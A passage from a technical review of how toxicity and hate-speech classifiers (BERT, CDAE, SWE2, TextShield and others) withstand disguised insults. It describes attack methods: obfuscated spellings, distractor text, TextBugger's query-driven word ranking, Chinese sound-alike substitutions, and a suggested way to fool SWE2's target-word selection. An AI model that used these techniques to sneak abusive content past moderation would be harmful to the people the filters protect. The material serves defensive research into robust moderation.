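On Wikipedia comments, the CDAE caught 3.4 points more of the obfuscated insults than BERT, while BERT caught 7.2 points more of the insults diluted with distractors. When the attack combined obfuscation with distractors, adding the distractors barely lowered BERT's detection rate but lowered the CDAE's by 4.5 points, which eliminated its lead. Training on the same attack reduced the differences to 0.9 points for obfuscation and 2.2 for distractors.

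The tweets fit this pattern less well. The CDAE had higher recall under every attack, including distractors. BERT still had the higher F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic), under distractors (0.705 against 0.672), but it had also scored higher on clean tweets. Compared with clean tweets, BERT's F1 fell slightly and the CDAE's rose slightly. Kurita and colleagues point out that distractors in tweets were shorter. The test set has so few offensive tweets that a gap of two or three points amounts to only a handful of tweets.

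Training on both attacks also made the classifiers worse on clean text. On Wikipedia comments, BERT's F1 score fell from 0.685 to 0.653 and the CDAE's from 0.677 to 0.651. On tweets, BERT's score fell by 0.045 and the CDAE's by 0.010.

Character input alone does not explain the CDAE's results. ELMo has the same kind of character network, but it lost 36% of its recall on Wikipedia comments under the combined attack, compared with 33% for the CDAE and 34% for BERT. Kurita and colleagues conclude that a character network must be trained on perturbed words to become robust. *CharacterBERT* (2020) suggests that character input helps somewhat even without such training. It put ELMo's character network inside BERT and compared this version with the original on a medical reasoning task. Their F1 scores were less than 1 point apart without added misspellings, but the character version led by about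 5 points when 40% of the test words were misspelled.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing letters altered the sequence of word-piece tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words at the same rate of corruption. Across nine sentence-embedding models, the share of clean performance left at corruption rate $\varepsilon$ was about $e^{-k\varepsilon}$. The decay rate $k$ was about 1.5 for deleted words and between 5.7 and 8.7 for changed letters. At a corruption rate of 10%, this leaves 86% of clean performance after deletions and 42 to 57% after letter changes.

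That comparison exaggerates the difference, because changing 10% of letters damages about 41% of five-letter words. But by the same formula, deleting 41% of words would leave about 54% of performance, roughly what the best of the nine models kept. So misspelling a word hurts these models about as much as deleting it, and often more.

The other half of the pattern, that character-based models suffer more from added words, has some support in earlier work. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) attacked seven hate-speech classifiers. The two character-based models had an F1 score of 0.75 on unaltered hate speech, 0.55 to 0.61 on text with added typos or with numbers in place of letters, and about 0.5 on text with 10 to 50 common words appended. Most of the word-based models did worst on text with the spaces between words removed, where they scored 0.02 or less.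 However, the word-based models had different training data, and several also did badly on appended words.

BERT's resistance to distractors depends on what the attacker adds. In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) added positive words and sentences to comments instead of repeating the comments' neutral parts. This lowered the toxicity scores given by most of the BERT-type detectors they tested. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, added sentences cut the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.44. Training on such examples restored the score, but training on added words only partly protected against added sentences.

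Larger language models have a related problem. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested whether three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could pick out the harmful sentences in a numbered list. As harmless sentences were added, the models found fewer of the harmful ones, and a larger share of the sentences they flagged were harmless. The lists had up to 200 sentences, far more than most comments.

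### Averaging the two models

Because BERT and the CDAE fail on different inputs, Kurita and colleagues tried a simple way to combine them. They ran the two models separately and averaged their probabilities. This is an ensemble of already trained classifiers, with no network that learns when to rely on each one.

They report recall and F1, from which precision follows. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall:

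$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

The table shows results on Wikipedia comments under the combined attack. AUC, the measure Eger and colleagues used, is how often a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one.

| Model | Trained on | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | clean text | 60.4% | 59% | 0.901 |
| CDAE | clean text | 59.7% | 60% | 0.918 |
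| Average of both | clean text | 72.5% | 50% | 0.921 |
| BERT | same attack | 76.5% | 51% | 0.940 |
| CDAE | same attack | 73.3% | 51% | 0.932 |
| Average of both | same attack | 79.9% | 52% | 0.942 |

When trained on clean text, the ensemble has recall 12 points higher than BERT's but precision 9 points lower. It flags more toxic and non-toxic comments alike, and its AUC is barely better than the CDAE's, so much of the apparent gain could come from a lower effective threshold. When trained on the same attack, the ensemble has recall 3.4 points higher than BERT's and about the same precision, which is a real but modest improvement. The improvement is larger on the tweets, where AUC rises from 0.769 for either model alone to 0.827 for the ensemble.

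Kurita and colleagues attribute the gain to the models' different strengths. That is plausible, but averaging often helps even when the models are of the same type, and they did not test a pair of BERTs. They also tested the ensemble only on the combined attack, not on obfuscation or distractors alone or on clean text, so we don't know how much combining the models lowers accuracy on clean text, if at all.

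Other researchers had already found signs that spelling and word information complement each other. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) reports that adding short character sequences as features improved abuse detectors based on word embeddings. In *CharBERT*, Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020) later used a trained module to fuse character and word-piece representations within a single language model. They report better results than BERT-type models on both ordinary and misspelled text, though they tested general language tasks, not toxicity detection specifically.

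Google and Jigsaw replaced word pieces altogether. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads raw bytes and learns how to group them. It went into service in December 2021 for ten languages new to Perspective. On English comments with randomly disguised letters, it beat the word-piece models at every disguise rate from 10% to 50%. On ordinary English comments, its AUC was 0.977, slightly below the 0.982 of a BERT model tailored to online comments.

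The attack on BERT and the CDAE was static, because it altered each word in a randomly chosen way. An attacker who queried the ensemble, as TextBugger does, could probably hide more insults, and could add friendly words instead of neutral ones. Even against this simpler attack, and after training on the same kinds of changes, the ensemble missed 20% of the toxic Wikipedia comments and 40% of the offensive tweets.

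## SWE2: word, character and sound embeddings for English hate speech

*SWE2* (Mou, Ye and Lee, 2020) trains word, character and phonetic channels together as one classifier for hate speech in English tweets, whereas Kurita and colleagues averaged the outputs of two separately trained classifiers. Mou, Ye and Lee knew of no earlier hate-speech detector that used pronunciation. SWE2 applies its character and phonetic channels to only one word per tweet, the target word, and processes the other words through the word channel.

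### One target word and its surroundings

A tweet such as "he is an idiot and everyone knows it" goes through four steps:

1. A cleaning program removes punctuation and capital letters, and replaces usernames and links with standard tokens.
2. VADER, a tool that rates how positive or negative words are, picks the word with the strongest rating as the target, here "idiot". If no word stands out, the program looks for one that differs by at most two characters from an entry in a list of hate words. If that fails too, it picks a word at random.
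3. Two convolutional networks, which scan a sequence with small filters, process the target word. One receives its letters and the other its sounds, with an embedding of 20 numbers for each letter or sound. The sounds come from a pronouncing dictionary. If the word isn't in the dictionary, a network trained on the dictionary predicts them.
4. Two LSTMs, networks that take in a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary, process the other words as BERT or fastText embeddings. One reads "he is an" forwards and the other reads "and everyone knows it" backwards, so both finish next to the gap where the target word was.

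The last output of each LSTM serves as a guess at the missing word. Write $P_f$ and $P_b$ for the two guesses, $C$ and $S$ for the outputs of the character and sound networks, and $G$ for a summary of the other LSTM outputs. SWE2 lays them end to end:

$$V = G \oplus P_f \oplus P_b \oplus C \oplus S$$

A few more layers turn $V$ into a prediction. This is intermediate fusion, because each channel has its own network before the channels are joined. The target word never gets a word embedding, so the classifier's only information about it comes from its letters, its sounds and the neighbouring words.

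### Accuracy as more tweets are altered

To test robustness, Mou and colleagues altered one word in each attacked tweet. They chose a word from the hate list if the tweet contained one, and a random word otherwise. They then swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a character or substituted a similar one, all edits borrowed from the TextBugger attack. They altered hateful and legitimate tweets at the same rate, so that a misspelling alone would not reveal a tweet's class, and kept altered tweets out of the training data.

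The table compares the BERT version of SWE2 with the most accurate of seven older systems, a 2018 CNN-GRU, which puts a recurrent layer on top of a convolutional one. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and legitimate tweets.

| Tweets altered | SWE2, accuracy | SWE2, macro F1 | CNN-GRU, accuracy | CNN-GRU, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 0.953 | 95.7% | 0.927 |
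| Half | 96.7% | 0.934 | 91.9% | 0.887 |
| All | 95.1% | 0.902 | 84.1% | 0.783 |

Five-sixths of the tweets are legitimate, so labeling every tweet legitimate would give 83.3% accuracy. The CNN-GRU was barely more accurate than that when every tweet contained an altered word. Its macro F1 was still far above the 0.455 that this labeling would give, so it still detected some hate speech. Running a spelling corrector first helped it unevenly. In one tweet, the corrector changed a misspelling of "bring" to "brain".

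Mou and colleagues published scores under attack for only one of the older systems, the CNN-GRU, because it had done best of them on clean tweets. They gave none for a plain BERT classifier, which had scored 94.2% on clean tweets, so their results don't show how much SWE2 improves on BERT under attack.

Doing best on clean text is also weak evidence of robustness. *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (Mou and Lee, 2024), a later paper by two of the three SWE2 researchers, compared eight older systems on a different mix of data. The two most accurate on ordinary messages, one of them a BERT classifier, scored lowest on hateful messages with altered characters. Logistic regression on word counts scored highest on those altered messages, although it had ranked seventh on ordinary ones.

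### Removing one part at a time

The ablation shows where SWE2's robustness comes from. Mou and colleagues published results for clean tweets and for a test set with half the tweets altered. If altering a tweet has the same effect whatever happens to the others, accuracy on the altered tweets alone follows from the two published figures:

$$A_{\text{altered}} = 2A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{clean}}$$

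The last column of the table gives this estimate.

| Version of SWE2 | Clean | Half altered | Altered tweets only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.5% | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| Without characters | 95.9% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Without sound | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Without characters or sound | 95.7% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Without the surrounding words | 94.0% | 91.5% | 89.0% |

Without the character and phonetic channels, accuracy falls by only 0.1 points when half the tweets are altered, because this version no longer takes the target word as input and edits to that word have little effect. It classifies 95.7% of clean tweets correctly from the surrounding words alone.

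The two channels therefore improve accuracy on ordinary text by 1.8 points, but their advantage shrinks to 1.0 point when half the tweets are altered. On the altered tweets alone, the advantage is an estimated 0.2 points, or about ten tweets in a test set with roughly 5,000 altered ones. This estimate is rough. The same method puts the complete system's accuracy on altered tweets at 95.7%, but the measured accuracy was 95.1% when every tweet was altered. Still, most of SWE2's resistance to misspelling appears to come from the context.

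In the bottom row, the classifier used only the target word and still got about 89% of altered tweets right, so the letters and sounds do preserve some signal. That signal adds little in the complete system because the context is usually enough to classify the tweet.

Mou and colleagues credit the character channel with 1.6 points of clean accuracy and the phonetic channel with 1.5, because accuracy falls by those amounts when each is removed from the complete system. Yet adding either one to the version with neither raises accuracy by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. It is odd that two channels built from the same letters help so much more together than separately. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

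### Tweets that a word list could sort

Context and keywords were both unusually informative in this dataset. Of the 16,703 hateful tweets, 12,631 came from a collection that other researchers gathered by searching for particular hate terms and hashtags. Of the 83,515 legitimate tweets, 72,457 were random tweets left after Mou and colleagues discarded any with a listed hate word or negative sentiment. The data therefore contain few legitimate tweets that are angry or that quote a slur to object to it.

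A rule that flagged every tweet containing a listed word would do well on such data. About 12,300 of the hateful tweets contain a listed word, and none of the filtered legitimate tweets do. If the remaining legitimate tweets also contained no listed words, the rule's accuracy would be 95.6%, almost as high as the CNN-GRU's.

SWE2 caught 99.1% of hateful tweets with one listed word but only 69.0% of those with none, which make up about a quarter of the hateful tweets. So someone who avoids the listed words is more likely to get past SWE2 than someone who misspells them. The reliance on keywords also causes false alarms. For example, SWE2 flagged a joking tweet of thanks that mentioned the actor Dick Van Dyke, whose surname is on the list.

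Mou and Lee later combined five datasets into a harder mix, taking its legitimate messages from the hate-speech datasets. A CNN-GRU of the same design scored 86.0% on this mix, compared with 95.7% on the SWE2 tweets. The mix's roughly equal numbers of hateful and legitimate messages probably don't explain the drop, since SWE2 still had 95.3% accuracy when its own data were balanced in the same way. Mou and Lee did not test SWE2 on this mix. Their new classifier uses BERT's word pieces and has no character or phonetic channel.

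### An attacker that never consulted SWE2

The attack on SWE2 was static. For each tweet, the program tried the three kinds of edit and kept the one that moved the tweet's embedding furthest in the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate Google model. It changed only one word per tweet and never tested the edits on SWE2, so an edit that greatly changed the embedding may have had little effect on SWE2.

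The full TextBugger attack, which queries the classifier and can alter several words, does far more damage to similar models. Zhang ran it in *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection*, using data from one of the collections that SWE2 draws on. Accuracy fell to 11.9% for a CNN-GRU, 12.6% for a BERT model trained on hate speech, and 33.1% for HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. SWE2 was not tested, and these models were trained on different data. But the BERT models also use context, and this did not protect them from an attacker who could choose which words to alter.

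SWE2 can also choose the wrong target word. In "you idi0t, I love this", VADER has a strong rating for "love" and presumably none for "idi0t", so "love" would become the target word. The character and phonetic channels would then process "love", and the disguised insult would reach the classifier only through the word channel. SWE2 would not search for near matches to listed hate words, because it does that only when no word stands out.

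Mou and colleagues' own results are evidence of this weakness. VADER's ratings helped separate hateful from legitimate tweets before they altered the tweets, but not after. They present this as a problem for older detectors that use sentiment scores, but SWE2 also uses VADER to find its target word. An attacker could exploit this by misspelling the insult and adding one strongly positive word. Nobody appears to have tried this on SWE2.

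### How far sound helps in English

SWE2's test may undervalue the phonetic channel, because swapping or deleting letters often changes how a word sounds, while people who disguise words by hand tend to preserve the sound. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings, such as "republikan", from real posts. They also used TextBugger to misspell over 3,000 offensive words and found only 7.1% of those misspellings in a set of 34 million news comments, compared with 55.7% of the spellings they had collected.

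They then built a classifier that works from sound alone. It uses an extended version of Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and replaces the other consonants with digits, using the same digit for consonants that sound similar. For example, "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version can keep more of the start of the word, and treats look-alikes such as "0" as the letters they resemble. The classifier receives only these codes, so it cannot distinguish two spellings with the same code.

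When an attacker queried the classifier but used only the collected spellings, the attack success rate against the sound classifier was between 2% and 15% on three datasets, compared with 71% to 82% for BERT. When the attacker could also use TextBugger's edits, which need not preserve the sound, the rate rose to 86% on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying, slightly higher than BERT's 82% and 88%. Training BERT on altered spellings from a separate set of comments lowered its rates to 72% and 67%.

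A phonetic channel in English thus gives strong protection against edits that preserve a word's sound, but an attacker who knows about it can use edits that change the sound instead. SWE2's character channel should in principle cover some of these, but Mou and colleagues did not report results for the two kinds of edit separately.

*PHISH in MESH* (2025), a later Korean design, converts the whole text into a sequence of sounds, so it does not have to choose a target word. It combines this sequence with the written text through cross-attention, which lets each position in one sequence draw on the relevant positions in the other.

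### Newer classifiers that join BERT to characters

More recent English systems also process the characters of the whole text. Nanjundappa and Naganna (2026), in *A Hybrid Deep Learning Model with Gated Representation*, run BERT alongside a character network that scans up to 300 characters with filters three, four and five characters wide. Their cleaning step keeps digits and some punctuation so that stylised profanity reaches the character network intact.

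A gate then sets the weight of each channel separately for every text. If $B$ is BERT's output and $C$ is the character network's, the gate computes:

$$(g_B, g_C) = \text{softmax}(W(B \oplus C) + b), \qquad V = g_B B \oplus g_C C$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned, and the softmax function ensures that the two weights are positive and sum to 1. The gate could learn to shift weight from the BERT representation to the character representation for disguised words if its training data contains enough of them.

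The table shows the system's accuracy on two public sets of tweets, with and without its main parts.

| Version | Davidson tweets | OLID tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98% | 91% |
| BERT only | 96% | 84% |
| Characters only | 94% | 85% |
| Both channels, simply joined | 96% | 88% |
| Complete, without translated training examples | 97% | 86% |

The character channel clearly helped on OLID, as did extra training examples made by translating tweets into another language and back, which sometimes replaced a disguised word with a plain one. But Nanjundappa and Naganna tested only on the original tweets. Some of these contain creative spellings, but nobody altered them to defeat the classifier, so the results measure accuracy on ordinary tweets, not robustness.

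*Extended LSTM* (Mohammad, 2025) combines three kinds of word embedding, including fastText and BERT, with a character network. The system reached 96.0% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.88 on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, again on unaltered text. Mohammad argues that the three embeddings complement one another because the correlations between them are all below 0.5. But one misspelling changes the input to all three, so they could still fail together despite their low correlation on ordinary text.

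*Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tests a hybrid without a character channel on 3,000 tweets with random errors, a kind of test that the gated system lacks. The hybrid adds a structured map of concepts to RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. Deleting 15% of characters, enough to damage more than half of all five-letter words, cut RoBERTa's F1 score from 97.5% to 76.2% and the hybrid's from 98.5% to 79.6%. The hybrid's score fell by 2.4 points less, even though the concept map has nothing to do with spelling.

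## TextShield: meaning, shape and sound embeddings for Chinese abuse and pornography

SWE2 has a phonetic channel for only one word per tweet. TextShield, which Li and colleagues built for Chinese, gives every character in a comment three embeddings, for its meaning, shape and sound. Before the embedding step, a correction program tries to restore disguised words. Li and colleagues tested the embeddings and the correction program, separately and together, on ordinary comments, on disguised comments from real websites, and against an attacker who could query the complete system.

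### Why Chinese invites substitutions

Chinese has more than 50,000 characters, about 3,500 of them in common use, and they share a small number of syllables. One large dictionary lists 149 characters for the syllable "yì". Many characters also share parts. For example, 赌 ("gamble") and 堵 ("block") are both pronounced "du" and differ only in their left-hand component, so swapping them preserves a word's sound and most of its appearance.

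Such swaps are hard to detect automatically. A misspelled English word is usually missing from the dictionary, but a disguised Chinese word consists of real characters with meanings of their own. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so a program must work out from context which characters form a word before it can tell that one is wrong.

People also swap characters for fun. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) includes the harmless post 我不李姐, literally "I'm not Miss Li". Readers take it to mean "I don't understand", because 李姐 sounds like 理解 ("understand"). A classifier that treated every substitution as abuse would flag such posts.

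Li and colleagues collected 2,000 disguised abusive posts and 2,000 disguised pornographic ones from Chinese websites. Over 98% of them fitted one of six types of perturbation:

| Type | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | adds a meaningless character | 没有 (there is no) → 没t有 |
| Pinyin conversion | spells the word in Latin letters, sometimes with a further change | 智障 (idiot) → zhi zhang, zhi zha.ng, Zhi zhang |
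| Splitting | writes the parts of a character separately | 炸弹 (bomb) → 火乍弓单 |
| Traditional form | uses the older, more complex version of a character | 裸体 (nude) → 裸體 |
| Look-alike | uses a character of similar shape | 赌博 (gambling) → 堵搏 |
| Sound-alike | uses a character with the same pronunciation | 色情 (pornography) → 涩情 |

The most common perturbations in the real posts were insertions and conversions to Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in the Latin alphabet. Traditional characters were rare, probably because moderation services can easily convert them to simplified ones.

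### Translating disguised text into ordinary text

TextShield's correction program is a machine translation model that translates disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese. Its first half, the encoder, turns each character of the comment into a list of numbers $h_j$ that reflects the character and its context. Its second half, the decoder, produces the corrected text one character at a time. For the output character at position $i$, it takes a weighted average of the encoder's lists:

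$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. The model learns to put most of the weight on the characters that matter for position $i$. The probability of a corrected text $x^*$, given the disguised text $x$, is then the product of the probabilities of its characters:

$$P(x^* \mid x) = \prod_i P(x^*_i \mid x^*_1, \ldots, x^*_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The program searches for the most probable text, keeping several candidates as it goes. Most characters need no correction, so the model also has a shortcut for copying them.

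Li and colleagues trained one corrector for abuse and one for pornography, each on 2 million pairs of disguised and original sentences. Half the pairs came from film comments and half from the abuse or pornography data. A program generated the disguised versions using the six types of disguise in the table.

The correctors worked better on generated disguises than on real ones. The word error rate is the number of edits needed to turn a text into the correct version, divided by the length of the correct version. For abuse, correction cut this rate from 19.8% to 5.1% on generated test pairs (a 74% reduction) and from 29.2% to 12.2% on real posts (a 58% reduction). For pornography, it cut the rate by 72% on generated text and 42% on real posts.

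Existing spelling correctors did much worse. Pycorrector, an open-source program, raised the error rate on the real abusive posts to 31.9%, and a commercial corrector from Baidu left it almost unchanged at 29.1%.

The TextShield correctors fixed more than 60% of the insertions in real posts, but fewer than 20% of the sound-alikes in abusive posts and fewer than 30% in pornographic ones. Most sound-alikes were therefore left for the phonetic channel to handle.

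### Three embeddings for each character

The corrected text goes to a classifier that turns each character into three lists of 128 numbers:

- The meaning embedding comes from skip-gram, a method that learns to predict the neighbours of each character. Characters that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar embeddings. 赌 and 堵 have different meanings and appear in different surroundings, so their embeddings should differ.
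- The glyph embedding comes from a small image network that processes a 24 by 24 pixel colour picture of the character. Eger and colleagues kept their pictures fixed, but this network learns together with the rest of the classifier.
- The phonetic embedding comes from applying skip-gram to the Pinyin of the text. 色 and 涩 both become "se", so they have exactly the same embedding.

Skip-gram gives each character $a$ two lists of numbers, $u_a$ for its role as the central character and $v_a$ for its role as a neighbour. The probability that $b$ appears near $a$ is:

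$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{e^{v_b \cdot u_a}}{\sum_k e^{v_k \cdot u_a}}$$

Training raises this probability for characters that really do appear together. The finished embedding of $a$ is $u_a$.

Li and colleagues combined the three embeddings in two ways: early fusion, which joins them before processing, and intermediate fusion, which passes each embedding through its own network first. They tried both with two standard classifiers, TextCNN and BiLSTM. TextCNN scans the text with small filters that cover two, three or four characters at a time, while BiLSTM processes it one character at a time in both directions.

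The corrector and the embeddings work together in one example from the paper, a comment calling an author an idiot whose novels are rubbish that no one wants to read. An undefended BiLSTM classifier rated the comment 98.3% toxic. After three alterations (智障 to 智樟 in "idiot", 垃圾 to 垃极 in "rubbish" and an inserted "t" in "no one"), the classifier rated it 71.3% normal. The corrector restored "idiot" and "no one" but missed "rubbish", which brought the rating to 74.2% toxic. Adding the three embeddings raised it to 98.2%. The uncorrected character, 极, looks like the original 圾 and has the same Pinyin, "ji", so its glyph and phonetic embeddings could still be close to those of the original.

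### Accuracy on ordinary comments

Each of the two datasets has 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal comments, about 40 characters long on average, from sites such as the social network Weibo and the shopping site Taobao. Alibaba's moderation service, GreenNet, gave the comments provisional labels, and native speakers then labelled them again. People also checked that none contained a disguised word.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary comments.

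| Defence | TextCNN, abuse | TextCNN, porn | BiLSTM, abuse | BiLSTM, porn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 90% | 86% | 87% |
| Early fusion | 85% | 89% | 84% | 86% |
| Intermediate fusion | 87% | 89% | 85% | 88% |
| Correction only | 87% | 89% | 84% | 86% |
| Early fusion and correction | 86% | 88% | 84% | 85% |
| Intermediate fusion and correction | 88% | 89% | 85% | 87% |

Intermediate fusion with correction lost at most 1 point, while early fusion alone lost up to 3. Each test set has 2,000 comments, so a difference of 1 point is about 20 comments and could easily be due to chance. Pycorrector lost 2 to 4 points because it sometimes treated toxic words as misspellings and replaced them.

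### Accuracy on real disguised posts

The next table shows results on the posts that people had disguised themselves, limited to those with at most one perturbation.

| Defence | TextCNN, abuse | TextCNN, porn | BiLSTM, abuse | BiLSTM, porn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 49.6% | 35.0% | 47.7% |
| Early fusion | 79.0% | 75.3% | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| Intermediate fusion | 71.4% | 77.7% | 63.1% | 74.4% |
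| Correction only | 85.7% | 90.9% | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| Early fusion and correction | 92.3% | 92.8% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Intermediate fusion and correction | 92.2% | 94.4% | 89.2% | 93.2% |

Fusion alone raised accuracy by 23 to 30 points, even though these classifiers had trained only on undisguised text. By contrast, the visual embeddings of Eger and colleagues helped with word labelling only when combined with adversarial training. The phonetic channel may explain the difference, because it receives the same input for a character and its exact sound-alike.

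Correction on its own helped more, raising accuracy by 37 to 45 points. Adding intermediate fusion raised it by another 3.5 to 9 points. This cut the share of abusive posts that TextCNN missed from 14.3% to 7.8%. On abusive posts with more than three perturbations, TextCNN with intermediate fusion and correction still scored 90.4%.

These posts are the best evidence that TextShield works on disguises people really use, since no program generated them. But all of them are toxic, so accuracy is just the share that the classifier flagged, and a classifier that flagged every unusual spelling would have scored 100%. Li and colleagues did not test harmless posts with playful substitutions, such as the one about "Miss Li", so it is unknown how often TextShield would wrongly flag them.

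### How TextBugger finds the words to change

The real posts are a static test, because nobody wrote them to fool TextShield. For a stronger one, Li and colleagues used TextBugger, which ranks words by how much confidence the classifier loses when the attacker deletes them. If $F_y$ is the confidence in the correct label $y$, the importance of the word at position $j$ is:

$$C_j = F_y(w_1, \ldots, w_m) - F_y(w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1}, w_{j+1}, \ldots, w_m)$$

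In a made-up example, a classifier rates a comment 98% toxic. Removing "idiot" lowers the rating to 60%, and removing "author" lowers it to 97%, so "idiot" has an importance of 38 points and "author" has an importance of 1. TextBugger starts with "idiot" and tries each available disguise. If 智樟 lowers the rating to 80% and "zhi zhang" lowers it to 55%, TextBugger keeps "zhi zhang". If the classifier still labels the comment toxic, TextBugger moves on to the next most important word.

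This search accounts for most of the attack's success. On English toxic comments, Li and colleagues found that altering 10% of the words at random fooled three classifiers at most 1.4% of the time. When TextBugger could use the classifiers' internal calculations to rank the words, it fooled them 82.5% to 94.8% of the time while altering about the same share of words. When it could only send queries, it fooled Perspective 60.1% of the time.

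Li and colleagues adapted TextBugger to Chinese by replacing its English edits with the six types of perturbation. They allowed at most four perturbations per text and required the altered text to stay close to the original in meaning.

### What fusion and correction each contribute

In the adaptive attack, TextBugger queried the corrector and classifier as one system. If the corrector undid an alteration, the attacker would see no change in the classifier's confidence and could try a different alteration. Li and colleagues attacked 2,000 correctly classified texts for each version of the system. Successful attacks took about 60 to 70 queries each. The table gives the attack success rates.

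| Classifier and task | No defence | Intermediate fusion | Correction only | Both | Fusion's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN, abuse | 86.0% | 62.2% | 37.5% | 21.9% | 31% |
| TextCNN, porn | 83.9% | 59.5% | 42.8% | 23.6% | 36% |
| BiLSTM, abuse | 89.1% | 55.5% | 45.0% | 23.8% | 42% |
| BiLSTM, porn | 84.6% | 55.0% | 54.8% | 28.9% | 50% |

The last column is an estimate, because each part's contribution depends on which is added first. For TextCNN on abuse, fusion lowers the success rate by 23.8 points when added first and by 15.6 when added second, for an average of 19.7. Correction lowers it by 48.5 points when added first and by 40.3 when added second, for an average of 44.4. The two averages add up to the total improvement of 64.1 points, of which fusion accounts for 31%.

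Correction therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in robustness for TextCNN. For BiLSTM, fusion accounted for between two-fifths and half. In three of the four cases, the three channels were not the main source of TextShield's robustness. With fusion alone, attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

Fusion and correction also complement each other. If each had cut the attack success rate by the same proportion with or without the other, the combined rate for TextCNN on abuse would have been $0.622 \times 0.375 / 0.860$, or 27.1%. The measured rate was 21.9%, and the rates in the other three cases were also lower than predicted this way. This is probably because the corrector removes many insertions, which the embeddings handle less well, and the phonetic channel handles the sound-alikes that the corrector misses.

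Early fusion gave less protection to TextCNN. On abuse, attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time against early fusion alone and 24.0% of the time when correction was added. For BiLSTM on pornography, however, early fusion with correction had the lowest attack success rate, 24.7%.

These results do not show which channel matters most, because Li and colleagues never removed the glyph or phonetic channel on its own. They also didn't test three copies of the meaning channel, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from a larger network. Nor do they say whether the 2,000 texts included harmless comments. If they did, some of the attack's successes were harmless comments that it made the classifier flag as toxic.

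Intermediate fusion and correction together still have a large effect. TextCNN classified 88% of ordinary abuse comments correctly with or without the two defences. If the attack succeeds at the same rates across the whole test set, it would reduce accuracy to about 12% without defences and to about 69% with both.

### Why the transfer attack looks so much weaker

Li and colleagues also ran a transfer attack. They collected 1,000 altered texts that had fooled each undefended classifier, then tried the same texts on the defended versions. The results for TextCNN on abuse were:

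| Defence | Transfer attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 35.4% | 68.7% |
| Intermediate fusion | 37.1% | 62.2% |
| Correction only | 21.9% | 37.5% |
| Intermediate fusion and correction | 8.8% | 21.9% |

Intermediate fusion alone stopped nearly two-thirds of transfer attacks but little more than a third of adaptive attacks. In the other three cases, the success rate against intermediate fusion rose from 28–32% under the transfer attack to 55–60% under the adaptive attack. Against the complete system, the adaptive attack succeeded between two and three times as often as the transfer attack.

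These two rates understate the gap because they start from different texts. The transfer attack used only texts that had already fooled the undefended classifier, and the attacker succeeded in fooling it only 86% of the time. As a share of all correctly classified texts, the transfer attack on intermediate fusion would succeed about $0.86 \times 0.371$, or 32%, of the time.

The transfer attack also ranks the defences unreliably. For TextCNN on abuse, it makes early and intermediate fusion look about equal, but intermediate fusion is more robust when the attacker adapts. For BiLSTM on abuse, early fusion with correction does better than intermediate fusion with correction under the transfer attack (7.5% against 11.3%) but worse under the adaptive attack (26.8% against 23.8%).

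When TextBugger attacks an undefended classifier, it may choose a sound-alike that damages the meaning embedding. The same edit leaves the phonetic embedding intact, so it often fails against a classifier that also uses that embedding. An attacker who queries the fused classifier would see the edit fail and choose one that damages all three embeddings.

### Commercial services and English reviews

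Li and colleagues ran the same attack on four Chinese moderation services whose operators said they could handle look-alikes and sound-alikes.

| System | Abuse, accuracy | Abuse, success rate | Porn, accuracy | Porn, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba GreenNet | 77.8% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 76.3% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Huawei Moderation | 70.4% | 88.8% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
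| Netease Yidun | 80.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| TextShield (TextCNN, intermediate fusion) | 88.0% | 21.9% | 89.0% | 23.6% |

The services were about as easy to fool as the undefended TextCNN, so whatever protection they had against disguised text did little against an attacker who could query them. The accuracy figures are less comparable because TextShield had trained on comments from the same collection, with the same definition of abuse, while the services had their own data and policies. The services may also have changed since 2020. Several of the researchers worked at Alibaba, and they were adding TextShield to GreenNet at the time.

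Li and colleagues also tested TextShield on classifying English film reviews as positive or negative. They used meaning and glyph embeddings but no phonetic ones, reasoning that English spelling already reflects pronunciation. With intermediate fusion and correction, the attack success rate fell from 88.0% to 26.5% against TextCNN and from 78.2% to 28.5% against BiLSTM. TextCNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews hardly changed (75.4% before, 75.2% after). Li and colleagues did not test fusion or correction alone on the reviews. Given how much correction contributed in Chinese, the English results are little evidence of the glyph embeddings' value.

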